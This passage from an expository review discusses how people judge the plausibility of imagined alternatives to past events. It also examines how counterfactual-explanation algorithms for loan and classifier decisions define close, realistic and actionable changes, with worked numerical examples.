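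An imagined alternative seems more plausible to people when it is similar to the actual event or to other events they know about. Designers try to capture roughly the first kind of similarity with the nearest counterfactual, and the second is closer to data plausibility. An income of £31,000 may seem plausible to the nurse because it is close to her own £30,000, and £45,000 may seem plausible because several of her colleagues earn that much.

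### Imagining the same alternative repeatedly

If being easy to imagine made an alternative seem plausible, then imagining it repeatedly should make it seem more plausible, because repetition makes a scene easier to imagine. In *Coming to Grips With the Past*, De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) tested this with undergraduates. Participants thought of better versions of bad memories, worse versions of good ones, and different versions of neutral ones. For example, one participant with a neutral memory of buying coffee with a debit card imagined paying with cash. The next day, participants imagined a random half of their alternatives once and the other half four times, and then rated them on five-point scales.

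Repetition made the alternatives easier to imagine but seem less plausible. For better versions of bad events, the average rating for ease rose from 3.52 to 3.96, while plausibility fell from 2.89 to 2.59. Plausibility fell less for neutral events, from 3.93 to 3.86, though the researchers found no reliable difference between the kinds of event. The analysis included only 30 people's ratings, and the changes were modest. But the evidence is experimental, because the researchers chose at random which alternatives to repeat. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people judge plausibility simply by how easily they can imagine an alternative.

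The researchers attribute the drop in plausibility to people comparing the alternative with the facts. When people first imagine an alternative, it differs only slightly from their memory. As they imagine it again, they notice more of what would have had to be different, and it begins to seem far-fetched. The researchers suggest this may be healthy because it helps people accept what happened.

The opposite happens with future events. Earlier experiments that the researchers review found that people judge a future event more likely after imagining it repeatedly, perhaps because there is no actual event to compare it with. This could matter for how a bank words its advice. The more the nurse dwells on "if your income had been £45,000", the less plausible she may find it, whereas dwelling on "if your income reaches £45,000" may make the rise seem more achievable without making it any more feasible.

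In a related finding from outside the laboratory, Stanley and colleagues report that people found better alternatives less plausible if they had already thought about them before the study. But their statistics seem to show the reverse. Novelty and plausibility had a correlation of −0.27 for these alternatives. If higher scores mean more novel, as they do elsewhere in the paper, people found the newer alternatives less plausible. A misprint in the description of the novelty scale makes it hard to tell which reading is right, so the experiment on repetition is more reliable evidence.

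### Which alternatives come to mind first

People tend to think of plausible alternatives before implausible ones. In *Plausibility sampling rather than difficulty influences sequential selection of episodic counterfactual thoughts*, Morales-Torres, Miceli and De Brigard (2025) asked 136 people to recall an event from their own lives and imagine one way it could have gone differently. After rating that alternative, they had to imagine another for the same event, then a third and a fourth. They didn't know beforehand that they would need more than one.

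Plausibility fell by an average of 0.08 points on a five-point scale with each new alternative. In a second experiment with 332 people, the first alternative scored 0.38 points higher than the fourth. The paper gives the example of a walker who got lost in a forest and could imagine having brought a map or having met Bigfoot. These results suggest that people would usually think of the map first. The earlier alternatives were also more vivid. Difficulty rose by only 0.13 points between the first and the fourth, which could easily be chance.

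*Plausibility in episodic counterfactual thinking does not depend on the difficulty* (Morales-Torres, Miceli and De Brigard, 2026) is a longer paper that seems to include the same 468 people and adds two experiments. In one, with 91 participants, plausibility was related to both difficulty and vividness but did not depend solely on either. The other, with 77, showed the same order effect. The researchers conclude that an alternative's plausibility doesn't depend on how difficult it feels to imagine.

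The order effect alone is weak support for that conclusion. The slight rise in difficulty was in the direction Kahneman and Tversky would predict, and failing to detect an effect doesn't prove there is none. Participants also chose their own alternatives and all went through the same sequence, so the result shows which alternatives come first rather than what makes them plausible. The repetition experiment is stronger evidence, because the alternatives became easier to imagine but were judged less plausible. Ease may still have a small influence, as the correlations in Stanley and colleagues suggest, but it is unlikely to be the main basis of the judgment.

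### A model that combines closeness and likelihood

People may balance closeness to the facts against likelihood, rather than relying mainly on ease or always staying as close as possible to the facts. Lucas and Kemp (2015), in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. They illustrate it with a smoke alarm that goes off when someone cooks bacon. Whether it sounds also depends on background causes, such as which way the air is moving. In the model, when people imagine that day going differently, each background cause keeps its actual value with probability *s*, which Lucas and Kemp call stability. Otherwise, the cause gets a new value drawn from its usual distribution, which may happen to match the old value.

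Suppose *s* is 0.5 and an event happened that normally has a probability of 0.2. The model redraws the event with probability 0.5, and the redrawn version leaves it out with probability 0.8, so the event disappears from the imagined world with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the event normally has a probability of 0.8, it disappears with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. In general, an event that happened and has a usual probability of *p* disappears with probability (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*), and an event that did not happen appears with probability (1 − *s*)*p*.

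| What actually happened | Usual probability of the event | Chance that the imagined world differs (*s* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual event occurred | 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| A usual event occurred | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| A usual event failed to occur | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| An unusual event failed to occur | 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |

The model thus produces the preference for undoing exceptional events without a special rule for them. In this example, an unusual event is four times as likely to disappear as a usual one, and this ratio is the same for any *s* below 1. The model also produces the preference for downhill changes, since removing an unlikely event has a probability of 0.4 and adding one has a probability of only 0.1.

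The difference grows when people look specifically for a world with another outcome. Suppose Mr Jones takes the scenic route one day in five and leaves work at his usual time four days in five, and that changing either would have prevented his accident. Out of 100 imagined journeys, 54 leave both facts as they were (0.6 × 0.9), so the accident still happens. Of the other 46, the route alone changes in 36, the time alone in 6, and both in 4. The route therefore changes in 40 of the 46 journeys without an accident, or 87%.

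The same reasoning helps explain which causes people single out. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, ask why people blame a forest fire on lightning and not on the oxygen in the air, although the fire needed both. Lightning is rare, so by the rule above, people often imagine worlds without it but rarely imagine worlds without oxygen.

With *s* at 1, nothing in the background changes. This matches an influential theory by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which an imagined world differs from the actual one as little as possible. With *s* at 0, people would forget what happened and imagine a typical day. Lucas and Kemp found that a value of 0.53 best fitted their experiments. They used one value for every background cause to keep the test strict, but they note that separate values could reflect how some things are more mutable than others.

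The experiments were about hormones in laboratory mice, which few people have strong expectations about. In the simplest one, participants read that two unrelated hormones, A and B, each occur in a very small number of mice, but that one particular mouse has both. They took the very small number to be about 10 in 100. They then judged whether this mouse would still have had hormone B if it had lacked hormone A. Someone who ignored the actual mouse would put the chance at 10%, while changing as little as possible about it would give 100%. With *s* at 0.53, the model predicts about 58%.

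Participants answered 53% on average when the question was about observing that hormone A was absent, and 72% when it was about a special feed that had prevented the hormone from forming. Comparison groups, who knew nothing about the hormones this mouse really had, averaged 41% and 46%, respectively. The facts about the actual mouse therefore influenced people's answers but did not fully determine them.

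The measurements are rough, however. An answer of 41% is far above the 10% that the story implied, perhaps because the researchers converted yes-or-no answers and confidence ratings into percentages and counted a complete lack of confidence as 50%. They also excluded 47 of the 111 people in the main group for getting a check question wrong. The model predicts the same answer to both questions, but participants answered them differently. Lucas and Kemp suggest that some participants suspected a hidden cause behind both hormones.

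The difference between observing something and bringing it about matters more when one fact causes another. Suppose someone cooks bacon on 90% of days and the air carries the smoke to the alarm 90% of the time. Today both happened, and the alarm sounded. If somebody had disabled the alarm, its silence would not be evidence about whether bacon was cooking, and with *s* at 0.5 the model gives a 95% chance that it still would have been. If the alarm had stayed silent without being disabled, either nobody cooked bacon or the air moved differently. These are equally likely, so the chance of bacon falls to just under 49%. In an experiment with a similar chain of hormones, participants were also more willing to revise an earlier cause after an observation than after an intervention.

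When a bank writes "if your income had been £45,000", it doesn't say how the income would have come about. An algorithm that changes the income and holds everything else constant models the change as an intervention. A reader may instead treat it as an observation, look for a reason, such as a promotion or a different career, and judge the plausibility of the whole story. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same sentence is plausible because they are imagining different situations.

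### Closeness in numbers and closeness in causes

In the Lucas and Kemp model, imagined worlds stay close to the actual one by keeping its background causes, though they may differ from it numerically. *Causal inference shapes counterfactual plausibility* (Quillien, Szollosi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of John, whose drive to work usually takes 20 to 30 minutes but took 40 today. If it had taken less than 40 minutes, how long would it have taken? An answer of 25 minutes would be typical and 39 would be closest to the facts, but an answer in between, such as 33, seems more natural than either. People may find 33 plausible just because it is near 40, or they may infer that traffic was heavy today and imagine a day on which it was still fairly heavy.

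To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers invented an animal called the yorgi, which eats between one and ten berries a day. On days when it has a certain enzyme in its blood, it eats very few berries or very many, and on other days it eats a moderate number. Participants studied records covering 40 days. They then learned that on another day the yorgi had eaten, for example, one berry. They rated how strongly they agreed that, if it had eaten more than one, it would have eaten two, three and so on up to ten.

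A yorgi that eats only one berry probably has the enzyme, and with the enzyme it could easily have eaten nine or ten. Someone who judges by numerical closeness should instead favour two or three. Participants who had learned that the enzyme controls the animal's appetite shifted towards extreme numbers when it had eaten one berry or ten, and towards moderate numbers when it had eaten five or six. Another group saw the same 40 days of records but learned instead that eating affects the enzyme. This group showed little or none of the pattern, as did a group for whom the enzyme and eating were unrelated.

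This is experimental evidence that people use causes to decide which alternatives are plausible. Participants also generally gave higher ratings to numbers near the actual one, although this tendency wasn't statistically reliable in the group that learned that eating affects the enzyme. An extended version of the Lucas and Kemp model predicted the average ratings with a correlation of 0.96, better than versions that used only typical values or only actual ones. In the best-fitting version, the stability was 0.64 for the enzyme but only 0.09 for all the other influences on appetite, so people apparently kept the cause they had inferred and let the other influences vary.

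The fit is good for averages, but Quillien and colleagues note that individuals varied. They don't claim that people run such simulations in their heads. They analysed data from only 207 of their 294 participants, excluding the others mostly for failing to learn the pattern of eating. The results therefore describe people who understand how the causes work, which many loan applicants do not.

Even so, the experiment shows a weakness in measuring closeness by numbers alone. A salesperson on commission who earned £15,000 in a bad year could plausibly have earned £60,000. For a clerk on a fixed salary of £15,000, even £18,000 might be implausible. An algorithm that measures only the change in income will treat the clerk's extra £3,000 as far closer to reality than the salesperson's extra £45,000.

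### Alternatives that are both likely and valuable

In one version of Dixon and Byrne's card game, participants split fairly evenly between Peter's usual €10 bet and an unusual €30 bet. A model based only on closeness and likelihood has trouble explaining this split. The Lucas and Kemp rule strongly favours the usual bet, because a redrawn bet will most often be €10. But the two bets also differed in value, since €10 would only have reduced Peter's loss, while €30 might have won him the game.

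This difference matters in the account of Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), who propose that alternatives come to mind when they are both likely and valuable. De Brigard describes their model in three steps. A person first divides up the possible outcomes, then samples from them, giving more weight to the probable and useful ones, and finally reasons only about the few sampled. This saves a lot of effort, since any event could have gone differently in endless ways. On this account, the €30 bet's value makes up for its low likelihood.

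Some evidence for the role of value comes from judgments about morality. Goulding and Friedman cite several studies in which both children and adults were reluctant to call an event possible if it broke a moral rule or a social custom. This reluctance is odd if people are only assessing whether the event could occur, but less odd if bad options tend not to come to mind. The nurse may never think "if I had lied about my income", although lying would have been easy and might have got her the loan.

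The results on the order of people's thoughts support the proposal's claim about likelihood but don't test its claim about value. Morales-Torres and colleagues asked how positive each alternative was only to control for positivity statistically. De Brigard points out that the model doesn't explain how people divide up the possibilities in the first place. He suggests that memory supplies much of the material, since imagining an alternative past draws on many of the same brain structures as remembering.

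If people do think of some alternatives because they would have been valuable, they may not consider all of those alternatives plausible. A refused applicant may imagine winning the lottery because the money would have solved their problems, without believing it could have happened.

### Reasoning about the impossible

People seldom come up with impossible alternatives on their own. Van Hoeck and colleagues observe that counterfactual thoughts rarely alter the laws of nature or of society. After a plane crash, for example, people are much more likely to say that it wouldn't have happened without a bird strike than that it wouldn't have happened without gravity. But people can reason about impossible suppositions when somebody else supplies them. *How people think about the truth of hypothetical impossibilities* (Byrne, 2023) showed this in four experiments with 185 participants in total.

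In each experiment, participants read an impossible supposition with one outcome and, on a separate occasion, with the opposite outcome. They judged each sentence without having to compare the two. The table gives one example of each sentence type from the first three experiments, with the judgment Byrne's account predicts.

| Impossible supposition | Relevant knowledge | Predicted judgment |
|---|---|---|
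| If people were made of steel, they would (or would not) bruise easily | Steel is hard | True with "would not", false with "would" |
| If Plato were identical to Timaeus, he would (or would not) have a small nose | Nobody knows the size of either man's nose | Either could be true |
| If houses were made of spaghetti, their engines would (or would not) be noisy | Houses don't have engines | Both false |

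The results largely followed these predictions. Participants rated how true each sentence was on a scale from 0 to 100. For steel-type pairs, the most common ratings were 100 for one sentence and 0 for its opposite. The most common rating was 0 for both sentences in spaghetti-type pairs and 40 for both in Plato-type pairs. Participants were more willing to say that both Plato-type sentences *could be* true than that both *are* true, which is reasonable when they don't know the facts. In the fourth experiment, many accepted both that sheep and wolves would eat a lot of grass if they were alike and that they would not, presumably because they imagined sheep-like wolves in one case and wolf-like sheep in the other.

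Byrne concludes that people treat impossible suppositions much as they treat possible ones. They try to imagine a world that contains both the supposition and the outcome, and use what they know about the real world to check whether the two are consistent. For example, a world in which people are made of steel and don't bruise passes this check, because we know that steel doesn't bruise.

Many philosophers would say that these participants are making a mistake. According to the orthodox view, which Williamson defends in *Counterpossibles*, all counterfactuals with impossible suppositions are true, or at least not false. He attributes the impression that some are false to an unreliable mental shortcut. As Byrne describes it, people compare a sentence with its opposite, and once one seems true, they treat the other as false. She found that people sometimes accept both sentences, which counts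 against the shortcut as a general account of how they judge but doesn't settle whether their judgments are correct.

People can judge what would follow from a supposition without believing that it could have been true, which matters for explanations of decisions. For example, they can judge what would follow if people were made of steel, though nobody thinks people could have been. Lewis's question of whether B would have happened if A had is separate from how plausible A was, and ordinary reasoners seem able to distinguish the two.

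People also keep track of which parts of an imagined alternative are imaginary. In an experiment Byrne describes, cameras tracked participants' eyes across four pictures as they heard that if there had been roses in a shop, there would have been lilies. They looked at the roses and lilies, and within a few hundred milliseconds of hearing the rest of the sentence, they began to look at the same flowers crossed out. For the next few seconds they alternated between the two pictures. Participants who heard "if there are roses then there are lilies" looked mostly at the flowers that weren't crossed out.

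People can therefore understand an alternative that they find implausible, or even impossible. If the bank tells the 41-year-old nurse that it would have approved her at 39, she can follow the explanation and learn that the model marks down older applicants. But she has no way to check the bank's claim, which in this respect is more like the example of Plato's nose than the one about steel people. General knowledge is enough for her to know that steel doesn't bruise, but not to predict what the lending model would do with a 39-year-old.

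## How explanation algorithms define realistic and achievable changes

A program that finds counterfactuals automatically needs a formula to score each altered version of a loan application. Designers have written formulas for closeness to the original application, plausibility given the data, and actionability. These formulas can lead to different counterfactuals even when the lending rule is very simple.

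Suppose a bank approves a loan whenever an applicant's income minus their debt is at least 30, with both in thousands of pounds. The bank refuses someone with an income of 40 and a debt of 20, because the difference is only 20. Written as (income, debt), this application is (40, 20). The bank would have approved (45, 15), (50, 20), (40, 10) or (60, 10).

### Closeness

Wachter and colleagues look for the altered application x′ that minimises

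λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the actual application, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered one, y′ is the required score, and d is the distance between the two applications. The formula penalises both missing the required score and changing the application. The weight λ sets the balance between these penalties, and the program raises it step by step until the score is close enough to the required one.

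In the loan example, f is income minus debt and y′ is 30. If d is the squared straight-line distance, a λ of 1 gives (43.3, 16.7), which scores only 26.7. A λ of 10 gives (44.8, 15.2), which scores 29.5, and larger values bring the answer closer to (45, 15). That point is the nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance, about 7.1 from the original, whereas (50, 20) and (40, 10) are each 10 away. Squaring penalizes one large change more than two smaller ones of the same total size, so this measure tends to spread the change over every feature.

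Adding up the changes instead produces a tie, because the changes in each alternative total 10. Wachter and colleagues recommend first dividing the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation, which is the typical gap between a person's value and the median. They chose a sum because it tends to give sparse answers, which are easier to communicate. Suppose the typical gap is 10 for income and 5 for debt. Then the sum is 1 for (50, 20), 1.5 for (45, 15) and 2 for (40, 10), so the program's advice is to earn more.

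The algorithm suggests changing income rather than debt only because incomes vary more than debts among the bank's customers, so a clerk on a fixed salary gets the same advice as a salesperson on commission.

The way an algorithm measures distance can greatly affect the changes it proposes. For one law student with an average grade of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, Wachter and colleagues' program proposed a grade of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. Grades span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even an unrealistic change in the grade counted as small. After the researchers divided each feature by its standard deviation, the program proposed a grade of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

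With images, the nearest counterfactual may look identical to the original. Other researchers had already used nearly the same calculation to fool image classifiers by changing pixels so slightly that people barely notice. Wachter and colleagues concluded that coming from a "possible world" is at least as important for a counterfactual as being close to the original.

### Resemblance to real cases

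Most attempts to keep counterfactuals realistic use the training data. Delaney and colleagues distinguish methods that aim for representativeness, meaning the altered case fits the data as a whole, from those that aim for prototypicality, meaning it is typical of its new class. They cite a finding that, in some domains, 30% of counterfactuals fell outside the range of the data when the method only minimised change.

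The least demanding test is whether each value falls within the range observed in the data set. *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) calls a counterfactual plausible if it passes this test and an outlier test doesn't flag it. The outlier test matters because a combination of values can be bizarre even if each value is common, as with a 41-year-old who has spent thirty-five years in one job.

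A more graded measure is the counterfactual's distance from real cases in the target class. One version uses only the nearest case, but that case might be unusual. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) therefore averages the distance over a sample of cases. Suppose the sample is three approved borrowers at (55, 5), (60, 10) and (65, 15).

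| Altered application | Straight-line distance from (40, 20) | Sum of changes | Average distance to the approved borrowers | Possible if income is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (45, 15) | 7.1 | 10 | 16.7 | No |
| (50, 20) | 10 | 10 | 15.3 | No |
| (40, 10) | 10 | 10 | 20.4 | Yes |
| (60, 10) | 22.4 | 30 | 4.7 | No |

By this measure, (60, 10) is easily the most plausible alternative, though it is by far the furthest from the applicant. The least plausible is (40, 10), the only one available to someone whose income can't change.

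Averaging also has a weakness. If half of the approved borrowers are at (40, 0) and half are at (90, 30), then (65, 15), midway between the groups, has the same average distance as a point inside either group, even though the bank may never have had a customer like that.

Density estimates avoid this problem by measuring how many cases lie around a point. A program can then return only points where the density is high enough. If the dense region of approved borrowers were a circle of radius 10 around (60, 10), the nearest acceptable counterfactual would be roughly (51, 14).

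Another approach uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress cases and then rebuild them. It rebuilds familiar cases well and strange ones badly, so the difference between a case and its reconstruction measures how strange the case is. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, point out that this measure ignores which class the case should belong to. In one of their examples, a program using it altered an image of a 5 until the classifier classified it as a 3, but the image still looked more like a 5. An autoencoder trained on all the bank's applicants might likewise rebuild (45, 15) well because many refused applicants resemble it.

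In one example, a model values a house below £500,000. Increasing the number of bedrooms in the input data, with the same floor area, might raise the prediction above that figure. This counterfactual is sparse and not far from houses in general, but it doesn't resemble houses that are really worth that much.

Van Looveren and Klaise therefore add a penalty for distance from a prototype:

θ‖ENC(x′) − proto‖²

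ENC(x′) is the compressed version of the altered case, proto is the average of the compressed versions of some cases in the target class, and θ is the weight of the penalty. The full formula also has terms for changing the prediction and for keeping the change small and sparse, and an optional term for the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

This doesn't usually make the program return the prototype itself. Suppose the prototype is (60, 10) and, ignoring the compression, the program minimises the squared distance from the applicant plus θ times the squared distance from the prototype. A θ of 1 gives (50, 15), and a θ of 3 gives (55, 12.5). Both points would get the loan, and both lie between the applicant and the prototype.

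The prototype averages only the K cases in the target class that are most similar to the original. Delaney and colleagues set K to five in their comparison. As K increases, the prototype becomes less typical of approved people who resemble this applicant and more typical of approved people in general.

An in-between answer may look as natural as 33 minutes did for John's drive. But people also consider what caused the actual event, whereas the prototype formula only averages positions. It doesn't account for whether this applicant's debt came from a one-off emergency or from years of overspending, which affects how plausible a debt of 10 is.

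The model's training data also differ from the events a person knows about. A refused applicant may never have met anyone who earns £60,000, but a score computed from the bank's records doesn't reflect that.

### Paths through the data

Even a typical counterfactual may be unachievable. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (*FACE*, 2019) give the example of a program that advises a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double their salary, which may be hard without first acquiring new skills. Their method searches for a path from the applicant to the counterfactual that passes only through well-populated parts of the data.

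It treats every case in the training data as a stop on a map and links those that are close together. The cost of a link is

−log(density at the midpoint) × length of the link

A step through a crowded region therefore counts as shorter than a step across an empty one. The user sets a minimum density for the destination and a minimum confidence for the model's new prediction, and can delete links that break a rule, such as those that would lower a person's age. A standard route-finding algorithm then picks the acceptable destination with the shortest route by this measure.

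Suppose two approved cases, (40, 10) and (60, 10), pass both thresholds. The data contain almost nobody between the applicant and (40, 10), so the density halfway is 0.01 and the single link has a weighted length of 10 × 4.6 = 46. A chain of ordinary cases, all refused or too close to the cut-off to count, leads to (60, 10). The density along it is about 0.5, so its weighted length is 22.4 × 0.69, or about 15.5. The method picks (60, 10), although it is more than twice as far away.

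However, the stops on the route are different people, and the data usually show each of them only once. A crowded route therefore doesn't show that anyone has moved from one stage to the next. There may be plenty of customers at every income from 40 to 60 because they entered different professions. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025), which extends the method, says that FACE works by "hypothesizing" that a counterfactual is actionable if such a path exists. Conversely, paying off £10,000 of debt may be feasible even if the bank has few records of people halfway through doing it.

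The thresholds also affect the results. In demonstrations on artificial data, Poyiadzi and colleagues began with strict settings and relaxed them until the method found a counterfactual. The strictest settings produced none, looser ones produced a good one, and the loosest produced a bad one.

### The cheapest permitted action

A designer can instead state directly which changes a person may make. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, look for the action a that minimises

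cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

The action must turn the refusal into an approval and belong to A(x), the set of actions permitted for someone with features x. These actions cannot change immutable features, and they can change some other features in only one direction. For example, a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one.

If the applicant's income can't change, the set contains only changes to debt. The smallest sufficient reduction brings debt down to 10, which gives (40, 10), and any lower debt would also work. An applicant with a fixed income of 25 would fall short of 30 even with no debt. In such cases, the method can prove that no permitted action would succeed. Searching the training data for a suitable example can't prove this, because a feasible change may exist but be missing from the data.

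Ustun and colleagues measure cost in percentiles, which show where a person stands relative to others. One of their measures is the largest percentile shift an action requires in any single feature. Suppose raising income from 40 to 45 moves the applicant up 8 percentiles and raising it to 50 moves them up 15, while cutting debt to 15 moves them down 10 and cutting it to 10 moves them down 20. Raising income to 45 and cutting debt to 15 then has a cost of 10, compared with 15 for only raising income to 50 and 20 for only cutting debt to 10. Of these three options, the measure favours the one that splits the change between income and debt. Another of their measures adds up logarithms of the shifts, so that climbing from the 90th to the 95th percentile has a higher cost than climbing from the 50th to the 55th.

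Measuring how much people would have to change to get approved can reveal problems with a model. Using data on 30,000 credit card customers, Ustun and colleagues trained several models that predicted about equally well. With one setting, everyone the model refused could get approved through permitted changes, and the median person had to move at least one feature by 20 percentiles. With another, some people had no permitted way to get approved, and the median for the rest was 39 percentiles. The researchers traced the lack of recourse to a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted, and suggested replacing it with one that recorded only recent defaults.

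The quality of an algorithm's suggestions depends on its list of permitted actions. For another data set, the researchers treated every feature as changeable except age and number of dependants. One set of suggestions for a 28-year-old included reducing the number of payments 30 to 59 days late from one to zero. Nobody can undo a late payment, although it may drop off the record in time. The suggestions also included increasing the number of payments 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. This is easy to do, but it is bad advice.

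Percentile-based measures of difficulty also rely on data about the population. They assign the same difficulty to a raise for two people at the same income percentile, even if one of them is caring for a sick parent and can't work more hours.

Researchers often reduce actionability to a single score. DFKI, a German research centre for AI, describes measures based on immutable features and limits on each feature's values. A common measure is the share of counterfactuals that satisfy all the constraints. If an applicant's income is fixed and only one of a program's three counterfactuals leaves it unchanged, the program scores one in three. A perfect score shows only that the counterfactuals satisfy the constraints the designer chose.

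### Actions that change other features

All these methods treat the difference between the two applications as a list of things to do, which can fail when changing one feature also changes others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore replace the altered application with an intervention in a causal model, a set of equations describing how features affect one another. If the person acts on feature i, its new value is

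x′ᵢ = xᵢ + δᵢ

where δᵢ is the size of the change they make. Any other feature takes the value

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + fᵢ(new causes) − fᵢ(old causes)

where fᵢ is the equation that predicts feature i from its causes. The program then looks for the cheapest set of actions that leads to approval once all these knock-on effects have taken place.

Suppose that people who earn more also pay off debt faster, and that debt equals 28 minus a quarter of income, plus a personal amount that depends on everything else. For the applicant, who earns 40, the equation predicts a debt of 18. They owe 20, so their personal amount is 2. If they raise their income to 48, the predicted debt falls to 16, and adding the same 2 gives a debt of 18, which is exactly enough. The applicant therefore needs to earn only 8 more, rather than the 10 required by the nearest counterfactual that changes income alone.

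Knock-on effects can also work against the applicant, as when a better-paid job reset one applicant's length of employment. If every extra £1,000 of income brings £500 of debt, raising income to £50,000 also raises debt to £25,000, and the bank refuses again.

Keeping the personal amount at 2 means assuming that nothing else in the background changes, which corresponds to a stability of 1 in Lucas and Kemp's model. People's answers implied a lower stability, so a reader may also imagine different spending habits and disagree with the program about what would have followed.

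Karimi and colleagues tested their approach on German credit data. One 32-year-old man had applied for $1,938 over 24 months, and a logistic regression or decision tree had classed him as a risky customer. The older method's recommendation was to wait six years. The causal method's recommendation was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which according to its equations would also shorten the loan to 22 months. By the researchers' measure, this took 42% less effort. Across 50 people with unfavourable predictions, the older method's recommendations required on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with the other.

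These figures don't show that people would find the causal advice easier. The researchers chose the formula used to measure difficulty for both methods, and they proved that, if the causal model is right, their method's advice can never be harder than the older method's by that formula. The causal model is the hardest part to obtain. The researchers drew the causal links themselves and estimated the equations from the data, and a wrong link would produce wrong advice.

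If the causal links are unknown, a bank could try to protect applicants by adding a safety margin. Ustun and colleagues suggest this for people who unknowingly change something that the explanation leaves out. In the loan example, advice to reach an income of 55 would still work with an extra £5,000 of debt. But *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* proves that no method can always provide an explanation that mentions only changed values and holds whatever happens to the other features.

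### When realism hides what a model does

Restricting counterfactuals to realistic ones can make them less informative about the model. Suppose that, because of an accident in its training data, the bank's model also approves anyone whose debt is exactly 19. The nearest counterfactual for the applicant is then (40, 19), which exposes the fault. A program that looks for typical approved borrowers would instead return something like (60, 10), which the model does approve but which gives readers no reason to suspect a fault.

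Restricting counterfactuals to actionable changes can hide discrimination in the same way. In the law school example, the program exposed the model's dependence on race by changing the student's race. A program that isn't allowed to change race can't expose it this way. Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual that doesn't change race is no evidence that race didn't matter.

Altmeyer and colleagues illustrated the problem using a classifier of handwritten digits. They used three methods to turn an image of a 9 into a 7. The classifier was very confident that each result was a 7, but the images looked very different from one another. The nearest counterfactual was almost indistinguishable from the original 9. The most realistic image came from REVISE, a method that searches only among images that a second neural network can generate. Much of its realism may therefore reflect what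 the second network has learned about 7s, rather than what the classifier has.

The researchers call a counterfactual plausible if it could have come from the true distribution of cases in the target class, and faithful if it could have come from the distribution the model has learned for that class. To measure faithfulness, they generate samples by starting from random inputs and repeatedly adjusting them, with some added noise, towards inputs that the model scores highly for the class. They then calculate the average distance between the counterfactual and these samples. They calculate implausibility the same way, but with real cases instead of generated samples.

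ECCCo penalises counterfactuals that the model scores poorly as members of the target class, and those for which its prediction is uncertain between classes. It doesn't use a separate network to measure realism. The table shows results for data on Californian house prices, with lower numbers indicating better results. The second model had learned to generate realistic cases as well as to classify them.

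| Model | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural networks | Nearest counterfactual | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Networks that also generate cases | Nearest counterfactual | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

For the ordinary networks, the most faithful explanations were also the least plausible. The networks had apparently learned something odd about house prices, which REVISE's realistic examples concealed. For the networks that also generated cases, the conflict between faithfulness and plausibility nearly disappeared, and REVISE and ECCCo did about equally well on both measures. Nearest counterfactuals were no more faithful than REVISE's for either kind of network, so giving up realism doesn't by itself make an explanation faithful.

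The measure of faithfulness has limits too. It depends on the choice of distance and requires access to the model's gradients, so it can't be used on decision trees, for example.

### Changing the model instead of the explanation

If a model's faithful counterfactuals are implausible, a designer can try to fix the model. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, generate counterfactuals while the model is still learning and use them to correct it. The training minimises

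prediction error + λ₁ × divergence + λ₂ × adversarial error + λ₃ × size penalty

The λs are weights. The divergence term compares each counterfactual with a real case from the target class. Reducing it raises the model's score for the real case and lowers its score for the counterfactual, so unrealistic examples become less likely to change the model's classification. The adversarial term trains the model to keep its original classification for unfinished counterfactuals that have barely moved from the original. The size penalty keeps the scores from growing too large.

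For an immutable feature such as age, the program ignores any difference between the counterfactual and the real case. The model then has to rely more on other features to tell the classes apart. The researchers proved that this makes certain simple linear models less sensitive to the protected feature, but they could only test the effect in other models.

They compared the method with ordinary training on nine data sets. On average, the distance between counterfactuals and real cases fell by about 16%. A stricter measure compares all the counterfactuals with all the real cases, and is zero only if the two sets have the same distribution. It improved by 25% on average and by up to 94%, though the largest gain was on artificial data arranged in concentric circles. The distance a person had to cover when some features were protected fell by 18% on average.

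The next table gives the results for the four real data sets. Adult contains census records, California Housing contains house prices, and the other two concern credit. Negative numbers mean counterfactual training made results worse.

| Data set | Reduction in average distance to real cases | Reduction on the stricter measure | Reduction in cost with age protected | Searches that found a counterfactual (ordinary → counterfactual training) |
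|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0% | 34% | 4% | 99% → 68% |
| California Housing | 11% | 63% | 44% | 100% → 100% |
| Credit card defaults | 10% | 50% | −18% | 100% → 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% | 25% | 66% | 100% → 94% |

The 0% and 4% figures for Adult were not statistically significant. The researchers calculated the other figures only from successful searches, so the last column makes some gains harder to interpret. In the credit card data, more than a quarter of searches found nothing after counterfactual training, and these may have been the cases whose alternatives were least plausible or required the largest changes. The researchers say that longer searches would find more.

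Protecting a feature didn't always work as intended either. The model for credit card defaults stopped using age, but the model for Give Me Some Credit became more sensitive to age, and its accuracy on ordinary data fell substantially. A model can also keep using an immutable feature indirectly, through correlated features.

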